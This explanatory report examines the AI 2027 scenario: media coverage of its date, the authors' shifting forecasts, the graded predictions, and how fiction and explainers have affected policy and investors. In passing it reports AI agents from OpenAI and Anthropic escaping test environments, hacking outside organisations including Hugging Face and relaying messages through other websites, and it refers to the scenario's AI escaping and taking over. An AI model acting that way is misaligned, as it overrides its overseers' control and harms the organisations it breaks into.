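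When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, two of its authors had median forecasts later than 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Eli Lifland's was 2031. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline forecast, had expected it to take about three times as long for AI to become a superhuman coder as the other forecasters expected.

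In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story stayed in 2027 because nearly everyone on the team still considered it one of the most likely years, and because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

Readers of the *AI 2027* website could easily mistake 2027 for the authors' median forecast. One note describes the story's progress during 2027, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone, as "roughly our median guess". The note is about the speed of that progress once it begins, which the authors thought could be up to five times slower or faster, but it reads as if it also covered the date. In November 2025, almost eight months after publication, AI Futures Project added a line explaining that 2027 had been the mode and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer".

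### How others repeated the date

80,000 Hours introduced its film as a tour of "a possible future where AI radically transforms the world by 2027" and said the film included criticisms. The description is fair, but "possible" is the only word in it that conveys uncertainty.

News reports became less accurate around the start of 2026, after Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a new forecasting model with later dates. A headline in Inc. began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Kokotajlo had not been confident of any year, and even in the AI 2027 story humanity survives until 2030. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

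AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists mistakes in how outlets reported the changes. Several outlets compared the old mode (the single most likely date) with a new median or with the model's default output, which made the delay look longer. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by two to two and a half years. Some outlets also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, which the model's website showed by default.

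The authors accept some of the blame because they had not prominently reported their old medians or new modes. They have since changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland told AXRP that the title had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He still thought the attention had done good, because many people came to see that AI could advance quickly.

### How the authors changed their forecasts

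The table shows the authors' median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half they announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
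| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The delay that made headlines was therefore small compared with the earlier changes, and the forecasters reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's part of it within three months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to AI completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected and to coding agents becoming much more popular. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI must handle tasks that take a human three years before it could replace a company's programmers. He lowered this to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His change shows how much a date calculated with a mathematical model can depend on opinion, in this case about a single AI model.

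In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a simpler method for predicting when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The method is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone comes at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

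Other reasonable inputs give different dates. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, and a correction to their survey results gives a doubling time of three and a half months. Those numbers would put the milestone in mid-2027. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, found an uplift of no more than 1.2 in one study, though it thinks the figure is too low. Starting from 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's doubling time would put the milestone in spring 2029.

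The authors' full model produced similar dates whether they used uplift, company revenue or the length of tasks AI can complete, which made them somewhat more confident. But they chose the inputs for all three methods themselves, and they admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased those choices, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors want to happen, so the year in its title is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

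Even 2030 is not the group's shared prediction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they wanted to set different scenarios in different years because they were uncertain. He said 2030 was the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen and later than he expected. Someone who remembers only the two titles might conclude that the group had pushed back its forecast for superintelligence by 13 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly described 2040 as the result of a proposed delay, but it did not mention 2030.

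### What came early, late or not at all

*AI 2027* makes many predictions that people can already check. AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and some of those for 2026 in its August update. The table combines these findings with later revenue figures from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

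| Prediction | Expected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents appear as personal assistants but few people use them | Mid-2025 | ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 and struggled to find users | On time |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% then, and 81% by the end of the year | Late |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October | Late |
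| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its US rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months | Wrong |
| AI does much of the coding at AI companies | Early 2026 | Use of coding agents grew very quickly | On time |
| China merges its AI projects and gives them priority for computing power | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Not at all |
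| The leader can keep out top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against current AI agents | Probably late |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year | End of 2026 | OpenAI was earning about $50 billion in late November | Close |

The last result depends on which real company is compared with OpenBrain, because Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's. In the scenario, AI has also taken some jobs and created others by late 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported Goldman Sachs figures that roughly match this. Companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023, while data centres had added an estimated 319,000 construction jobs above the trend.

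Coding agents were the scenario's best prediction, but they have sped up research less than it expected. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's progress in software research 50% faster by early 2026 and 90% faster by the end of the year. Its authors now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they published it. The smaller speed-up matters more than a benchmark score reached later than predicted, because the rapid changes in the rest of the story come from AI speeding up AI research.

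The biggest error found in the August grading was in the forecast of public concern. The survey the team uses to measure how important people find AI had shown no increase. The team wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, because people were clearly talking about AI more than a year earlier. But the result agrees with polls in which most Americans worry about AI and few make it their priority. The team had predicted that only 4% would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 polls, partly because even climate change got just 1% in early 2025.

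Some events came earlier than in the story. By the summer of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. In the story, nothing like this happens before 2027, and OpenBrain's safety team does not learn until that January that its AI might be able to escape and survive on its own. The government also acted sooner, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, whereas officials in the story become much more involved during 2027. Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, credited the story with predicting "something like the fight over Fable" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

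The authors estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress overall had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August they put it at 70–90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the August estimate left out old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that were well below the forecast. The February figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. A simple average of the individual predictions, nearly half of which were about computing power, where the scenario did well, gives 75%.

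Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, 7 points above the real result. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up since August. That month, the forecasters' model put the best AI at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and had the score rising 15 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 165 by early November, but Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The scenario doesn't predict scores on this index, but the jump means that the August estimate of the pace of progress may already be too low.

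The accuracy of AI 2027's early predictions is limited evidence for its later ones. AI 2027 bases its forecast through the end of 2026 mainly on existing trends and calls that part "substantially more grounded than what follows". Some of the early predictions described things that AI companies were already doing. Correctly predicting that people would use coding agents supports the claim that AI will speed up research, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems would turn against people.

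### Does the detail mislead?

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

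They found the same mistake among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate. The invasion made a break easier to imagine, even though it was only one of the ways a break could happen.

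*AI 2027* contains hundreds of details. If a story had just ten, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole story would have about an 11% chance of being right. Many details in *AI 2027* are much less certain than 80%. For example, Lifland told AXRP that the team had given the particular goals of the story's misaligned AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

However, a low probability for this story does not make an AI catastrophe unlikely. The story could be wrong about the year, the company and China and still be right that people lose control. Viewers who become more worried because the plot is coherent may be committing the conjunction fallacy. But it is also a mistake for critics to multiply the probabilities of the details and conclude that there is little to worry about, because the result leaves out the other ways a catastrophe could happen.

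The team also had to decide how surprising to make the story. Lifland described a world in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely next event would never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is 67%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have added more surprises, but each one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

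The main defence of such detail is that it exposes assumptions that can stay hidden in a general argument. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny" and told Lawfare that many plans for AI fail once someone works through them step by step. The team found this when it tried to write a happy ending for *AI 2027* in which solving the safety problems takes a long time. It couldn't find a believable way for governments to allow the delay, so the published ending relies on a fix that takes only a few months. *AI 2040* exposed another weak point, because almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks serious regulation within the United States should come first.

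Readers also found problems in the story that they could not have found in the bare claim that AI may resist control. Wei Dai asked why an AI clever enough to know that its developers had caught it would do nothing while they cut it off. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several possible answers, including that the objection might count against the hopeful ending.

The most useful corrections were to the numbers behind the story. Peter Johnson, a reader, pointed out that the timeline model assumed such rapid acceleration that it would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team replied that the formula only made sense for recent AI, but agreed that they should have made its influence clearer. Lifland moved his median forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. This is good evidence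 that the team responds to criticism, but they could have published the model for checking without the story.

The story may also have distracted readers from its main point. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that the techno-thriller about an arms race with China overwhelms the case for AI safety. Lifland was disappointed that people wrote so few good alternative scenarios. The detail mostly benefits the few people who examine it, while millions of others see the story without the probabilities. The best remedy is to put a probability next to the date wherever the story appears, including in the film and its title.

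### When the date passes or moves

The year 2027 has not begun, so its passing cannot have harmed anyone's credibility. In early 2026, Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that AI would match top experts by the end of 2027, close to the 21% in the invented example. That example shows how a forecast should change if the year passes without such AI.

The forecaster rules out 2026 and 2027 and scales up the remaining probabilities to add to 100% again. The most likely year becomes 2028, with an 18% chance, and the median moves from 2030 to 2031. If 2028 also passes without the event, the most likely year becomes 2029. The forecaster has followed the original numbers exactly, but to the public, they look like someone who keeps promising the same thing for next year.

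If AI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that should still count a little against the forecaster, who thought this outcome 79% likely. Compared with a sceptic who thought it 98% likely, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of about 1.2. If the forecaster had instead been 90% sure that AI would arrive, the factor would be almost 10. Headlines that present the date as a confident prediction therefore expose forecasters to a much greater loss of trust than their forecast deserves.

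It is harder to say how much trust they would lose. An experiment would test this more cleanly than watching the headlines. It could show people the same forecast as a single year, a median or a range, then tell them that the year had passed and ask how much they trusted the forecaster. For now, there are only scattered signs. The group built its reputation largely on a forecast that Kokotajlo published in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The later dates published in January 2026 do not seem to have lost him his official audience, since he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project.

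Bets test forecasts more fairly than headlines do because both sides agree in advance on what counts. Diego Basch bet the *AI 2027* team $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, with the bet to be settled in April 2028. He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, which suggests he is very confident.

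In August 2026, the group began forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. This makes sense for people campaigning for a slowdown, because a successful campaign should not count as a failed forecast. But it will also make the group's dates harder to judge. If governments intervene even slightly and a date passes, the group and its critics will have to argue about how much of the delay the intervention caused.

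## What influence on policymakers can be traced

Supporters of *AI 2027* like to mention a prominent reader, as Rodriguez and Cox do when they introduce it as a scenario "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". Even if Vance read it, that does not show that it changed policy.

### Five tests

A claim that a story changed policy is much stronger if it passes five tests:

1. The official saw the story, or heard about it from someone who had.
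2. The change in policy came afterwards.
3. The change contains something specific to the story.
4. The official did not already hold the view behind the change.
5. Rival causes, such as a real incident or months of staff work, explain the change less well.

A claim that a story influenced a policy is wrong if the official never came across the story or if the policy came first. But showing that an official saw the story before acting proves little, because officials see so many stories. Ronald Reagan and his wife watched films on Friday and Saturday nights at Camp David throughout his presidency, and a few of those films were bound to come shortly before a related decision. A specific detail shared by the story and the policy is harder to dismiss as coincidence. If a law set up an agency that had previously existed only in a novel, few people would doubt that the idea came from the novel.

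A match between a policy and a story's specific content is weaker evidence of influence when the story is a forecast. *AI 2027* tries to predict what governments will do, so a policy may resemble the story because the prediction was accurate. The government's fight with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 resembles the story in this way, but the resemblance doesn't suggest that any official got the idea from it.

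The famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember them for being good anecdotes. An official who watches a film about AI and does nothing leaves no record, and one who acts because of a video may prefer to credit an expert. The cases can therefore show that influence is possible, but not how common it is.

### *WarGames* and computer security

The best evidence of a film affecting technology policy concerns *WarGames*, which came out on 3 June 1983. A teenager hacks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* combines interviews with extracts from *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. Together they give dates for most of the links between the film and the policy:

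| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches the film at Camp David |
| 8 June 1983 | He describes the plot to officials and members of Congress, and asks General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen |
| A week later | Vessey replies that "the problem is much worse than you think" |
| The next 15 months | Government agencies exchange memos, form working groups and carry out studies |
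| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computers |

Reagan saw the film through a personal connection. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had met the Reagans as a child at his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the release, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, and he then arranged the screening through her office. Nobody else at the meeting on 8 June had seen the film, so Reagan told them the story himself, much as opinion leaders do in the two-step flow.

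Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, remembers that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could and that he had done it himself, but he meant the scene in which the hero uses a ring pull from a drinks can to make a free call from a payphone.

The film led Reagan to ask a question, and the directive his officials produced in response only partly matches the film. Both are about outsiders breaking into important computers, but the directive was mainly concerned with foreign intelligence services, which it said were already doing so extensively, and with terrorists and criminals. It also put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of protecting computers, an idea from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the agency. According to Lasker, the film's message was to keep humans in control of nuclear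 weapons, which is a different subject.

Experts had already been raising the same question. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years, with little success. He also advised the writers of *WarGames*, telling them that a hacker could get into a supposedly isolated military system because staff left a way in so they could work from home at weekends. Through the film, a real expert's warning reached someone who could order the Pentagon to respond. The government might well have written a similar directive eventually without the film, because its agencies were buying computers quickly and Latham already knew about the problem. The film most likely led the government to act sooner.

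New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) makes the broader claim that the film also led to America's first federal law against hacking. Lawmakers watched clips from it at hearings. But the summer the film came out, the news was also full of the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, so Congress had reason to act without the film. The clips are better evidence that lawmakers found *WarGames* useful for explaining the bill than that the film gave them the idea for it.

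Congressman Jack Brooks objected to the part of the policy that gave a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, thinks the film led both superpowers to take weapons systems offline and so made the world safer, but he offers no evidence that it affected the Soviet Union.

### *The Day After* and nuclear policy

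On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and leaves the survivors to die of radiation sickness. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) uses his memoirs, which repeat those words, to assess the film's effect on him, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

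The film clearly affected Reagan's mood, but he used it to support the policy he already had. He resolved to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons wanted nearly the opposite, and had organised viewing parties across the country, hoping the film would win people over. Reagan continued to insist on placing new missiles in Europe. He did speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, but he had announced it in March, seven months before he saw the film.

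Reagan's officials also presented the film as an argument for their policy. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers that the film showed nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had been based on this principle for decades. Two days later, Reagan said the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

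The film may have had a slower effect, and some people credit it with making Reagan more interested in arms control. But the two superpowers did not return to arms talks for more than a year, and a much more direct reason for alarm came within weeks of his diary entry. In early November, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for the start of a nuclear attack. Weinberg, the aide who watched films with Reagan, says that Reagan's views on nuclear weapons were fixed well before he saw any of the films and that he watched them for entertainment. An aide has reason to protect a president's reputation for serious thinking, but Reagan's actions support Weinberg's account.

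The film could also have influenced policy by changing public opinion. Polls suggest it did not, although Seismic's researchers said it did. A George Washington University poll found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. In another poll, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the broadcast, and fewer thought war was likely. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film came out.

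Support for a freeze had reached about 80% in some polls by 1982, so the film had few people left to convert. It may have done more to mobilise existing supporters. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film takes place, and members of one doctors' group appeared on over 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. But the groups involved had been campaigning for years, and Overpeck thinks they used the film more than it inspired them.

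Frightening people may also discourage them from taking part in politics. Powell describes a 1986 study of high school students by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, which distinguished between worry and despair about nuclear war. Students who often worried were more interested in politics than average, while those who thought humanity was unlikely to survive were less interested. The study doesn't show whether the students' outlook or their level of political interest came first, but it suggests that more fear doesn't necessarily put pressure on a government.

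### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's AI order

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report on the executive order President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, includes an anecdote from his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, about watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine near the start. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

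Reed's sentence suggests that Biden was worried beforehand, and the rest of the article confirms it. His cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings and his science advisers at two more. In June, a month before the film came out, he told campaigners at a meeting in San Francisco, "This is important. Take as long as you need."

The order's content doesn't show the film's influence either. It required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, building on promises companies had already made, and called for labels on AI-generated material. The reporters trace the call for labels to Biden's worry about fake images and voices, after he saw fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of sound.

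Other outlets made the anecdote their main story. Political scientist Daniel Drezner collected their headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. According to the AV Club, Biden "apparently started taking AI seriously" after seeing the film, which is the reverse of what Reed said. *Entertainment Weekly* wrote that Biden had signed the order "after watching" the film, which is accurate but implies that the film led him to sign it. None of the articles added to what the Associated Press had reported about the order.

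Drezner's scepticism here is more persuasive because he thinks popular culture sometimes does affect policy, and he has written a book on what zombie stories can teach people about international relations. He suspects that the fake images affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film mainly affected Reed, but he is guessing from a few quotations. His explanation for the headlines is convincing. More readers know about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI regulation, so editors put the film first, just as Drew Spartz put "murder" first in his video's title.

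### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he never named it, because Douthat had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the scenario a few days earlier in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vance added that he had not listened to the podcast. His remark is good evidence that he knew the scenario, though a politician may exaggerate how closely he has read something when talking to a host who admires it.

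thezvi's *AI #117*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI, reprints much of the conversation. Vance expected AI to make workers more productive, and doubted that it would put millions of truck drivers out of work. He worried more about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots, about a world in which no bank account was secure and about AI disrupting communications in space. He mentioned the paper right after these last two dangers. He did not bring up the one at the centre of *AI 2027*, an AI that pursues its own goals and takes over.

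Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He asked whether China would pause too, and feared that if it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People who wanted a pause disagreed about Vance's answer. The newsletter's author thought Vance was taking the question seriously and might accept a pause if China joined it. Others thought the story had failed, because it was meant to warn against a race but had left Vance thinking about how to avoid losing one. Neither side could tell how much of the answer came from the story. *AI 2027* describes a race with China, but American officials had been talking about competition with China for years, so Vance would probably have raised it even without reading the scenario.

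Vance's later statements give no sign that the story made him favour a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's resignation post, he told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything," according to PBS News' *Vance says Americans should not be scared of AI* (2026). He also distrusted the AI companies that were asking for rules, calling their requests "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules that addressed the risks, as long as those rules kept the United States ahead of China.

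Two weeks later, Vance directly rejected the idea of an AI takeover. In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, he complained of "doomerism" and said that many Americans think of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said. He thought competition and existing product liability law should come before any large new regulatory system. In December, according to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he complained instead that developers build political opinions into chatbots.

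Hacking is the worry Vance has raised most consistently. He brought it up with Douthat in 2025, and in September 2026 he called it the most obvious harmful use of the leading models. *AI 2027* also covers hacking, so it may have contributed, but by then AI systems had broken into real companies, and he could have learned of the danger from those incidents.

A vice president's public statements are an imperfect guide to his views because he has to support the president's position. Vance may have argued for more caution in private, and he might have been less open to a pause in 2025 had he not read the scenario. But The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (June 2026) still found it unclear how his thinking might become policy. He appears to have read the scenario, but there is no known decision that it could explain.

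### Sanders and the bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has done much more than Vance in response to warnings about superintelligence. He appeared with Jeffrey Ladish in a viral video on the subject, arranged a briefing for senators and introduced a bill to ban the technology. The video came before the bill and could have influenced it, but the case is unusual because Sanders took part in the video. He was meeting the researchers in person, and the video let him pass on their message to the public.

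*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned one-hour briefing on Capitol Hill on 16 September for senators of both parties. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No AI company was due to speak. Sanders said the senators would discuss the break-in and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity".

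Coxon's post appeared on 8 September, and Axios reported the planned briefing the next day. Sanders had probably begun planning before the post, since he could hardly have recruited three prominent speakers and set a date overnight. The break-in better explains the briefing. It was a real event, Sanders gave it as a reason, and he invited the person who had investigated it. It also stayed in the news that week because of new findings that the agents had used at least ten other websites to pass messages.

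Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

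This bill is closer to what AI risk explainers recommend than any other policy considered here. It uses their word for the danger, and its penalties match the comparison with nuclear weapons that many of them make. But the word and the comparison had both been common in the field for years. Sanders could have picked them up from Ladish, Hinton, a book or his own staff, so they suggest the influence of the AI safety movement in general, not of any particular video.

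It is also hard to tell how far his views changed. In February 2026, Sanders spoke at a Stanford event called "Who Controls the Future of AI: Oligarchs or the People?", a title that fits his long-standing opposition to concentrated wealth. By September he was talking about dangers to humanity. He may have adopted the second concern in between, or he may have held both all along and raised whichever suited the occasion. His earlier speeches and his staff's drafts of the bill could help settle this, especially if the ban appeared in a draft soon after a particular meeting.

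### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, which sponsored the SciShow episode on AI risk, also asks British lawmakers to support a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 had done so, including some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The wording matters because a campaign can easily make such a number sound like a parliamentary majority for banning superintelligence.

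The statement on ControlAI's campaign page notes that leading scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security. It asks only that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Supporters do not commit to a ban, a pause, a particular bill or a deadline, so a lawmaker who wants only mandatory safety tests could sign it honestly.

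The campaign clearly influenced the signatures, since ControlAI wrote the statement and asked people to sign it. Its influence on government policy would be much harder to show. The Labour Party had already promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the statement refers to that promise. If the government now kept it, the campaign might deserve credit only for the timing.

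The signatures also don't show how much videos influence lawmakers. ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers in person, and its online tool helps voters write to them. Some voters found the tool through videos such as the one by Siliconversations. A lawmaker might have signed because of a briefing, emails from voters or a colleague who had already signed. ControlAI could get some evidence of the emails' effect by comparing lawmakers who received many before their briefing with similar lawmakers who received few.

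### Agenda, language and justification

A story can play a part in politics without causing a decision, by putting an issue on the agenda, supplying the language people use to discuss it, or helping to justify a decision that officials have already made. The table shows how each case does on the five tests and which role the evidence best supports.

| Story and outcome | Official saw it | Change came after | Specific content | New view | Rivals weaker | Role |
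|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and the security directive | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably | Partly | Agenda |
| *The Day After* and nuclear policy | Yes | No clear change | No | No | No | Justification |
| *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order | Yes | Probably | No | No | No | Justification, after the event |
| *AI 2027* and Vance | By his own account | No clear change | No | Unclear | No | Agenda, at most |
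| Sanders's video and the bill | He was in it | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | Language |
| ControlAI's campaign and the signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | For signatures only | Language |

*WarGames* affected policy because one viewer had the authority to order an answer to the question it raised. McCombs and Shaw studied a different kind of influence, agenda setting among voters. Even a film that fails with the public can affect policy if someone with that authority asks about it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this kind of warning "the WarGames effect". He says the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, about a comet and an asteroid that threaten Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. He also says the films helped to bring about public hearings, but his interviews are better evidence of what the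 advisers hoped for than of what caused the hearings.

Borrowed language is easier to trace than influence on a decision, because researchers can search for matching words. New America reports that when Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983, he took phrases directly from the reports of an advisory council led by two science fiction writers, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. Those reports were policy papers, not stories. The same article mentions theories that Reagan got the idea from a death ray in a film he had acted in 40 years earlier, or from the glass domes in a series of Mars novels he read as a boy. Reagan knew both works before 1983, but their likeness to the missile shield is so loose that almost any story about a shield or a ray would match as well.

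Officials can also adopt a term without the argument behind it. By late September 2026, the Trump administration had started to call AI "super intelligence", as Vance mentioned in his remarks about Skynet. Safety researchers use the term for a future system they warn about, but Vance used it as another name for AI in general. Counting how often officials use the term would therefore be a poor measure of the safety movement's influence, because the count would include a speech that dismissed the movement's main fear.

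*Terminator* has helped officials on both sides explain their positions to the public. Coxon used the film to make his warning clear, while Vance used it to make such warnings sound childish. Shultz had used *The Day After* in a similar way, and Reed's anecdote made Biden's order easier to understand for people who would never read it.

An issue can also reach the top of the agenda without producing a policy. Within a week of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that humanity could lose control of the future. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described these warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected greater oversight and wrote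 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

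## How AI stories reach investors

Investors can act on a story about AI within minutes, without the hearings and staff work that come before a law. Their trades also affect prices, which are public, so it should be easier to trace a story's influence on markets than on policy. But many things affect prices at once, and investors may trade on a story they don't believe.

### Stories that spread like infections

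Narrative economics is the study of how popular stories affect the economy. In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) argued that people use stories, true or not, to justify decisions such as what to buy and when to invest. He discussed the Great Depression and the 2007–2009 recession as results of the stories people told at the time.

The theory borrows a model of infectious disease from 1927, as the Cato Institute's *Narrative Economics*, a review of Shiller's book on the subject, explains. Applied to a story, the model divides people into three groups. S is the share who haven't heard the story, I is the share who are spreading it, and R is the share who have stopped. Three equations give the rate at which each group changes:

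- Change in S = −cSI
- Change in I = cSI − rI
- Change in R = rI

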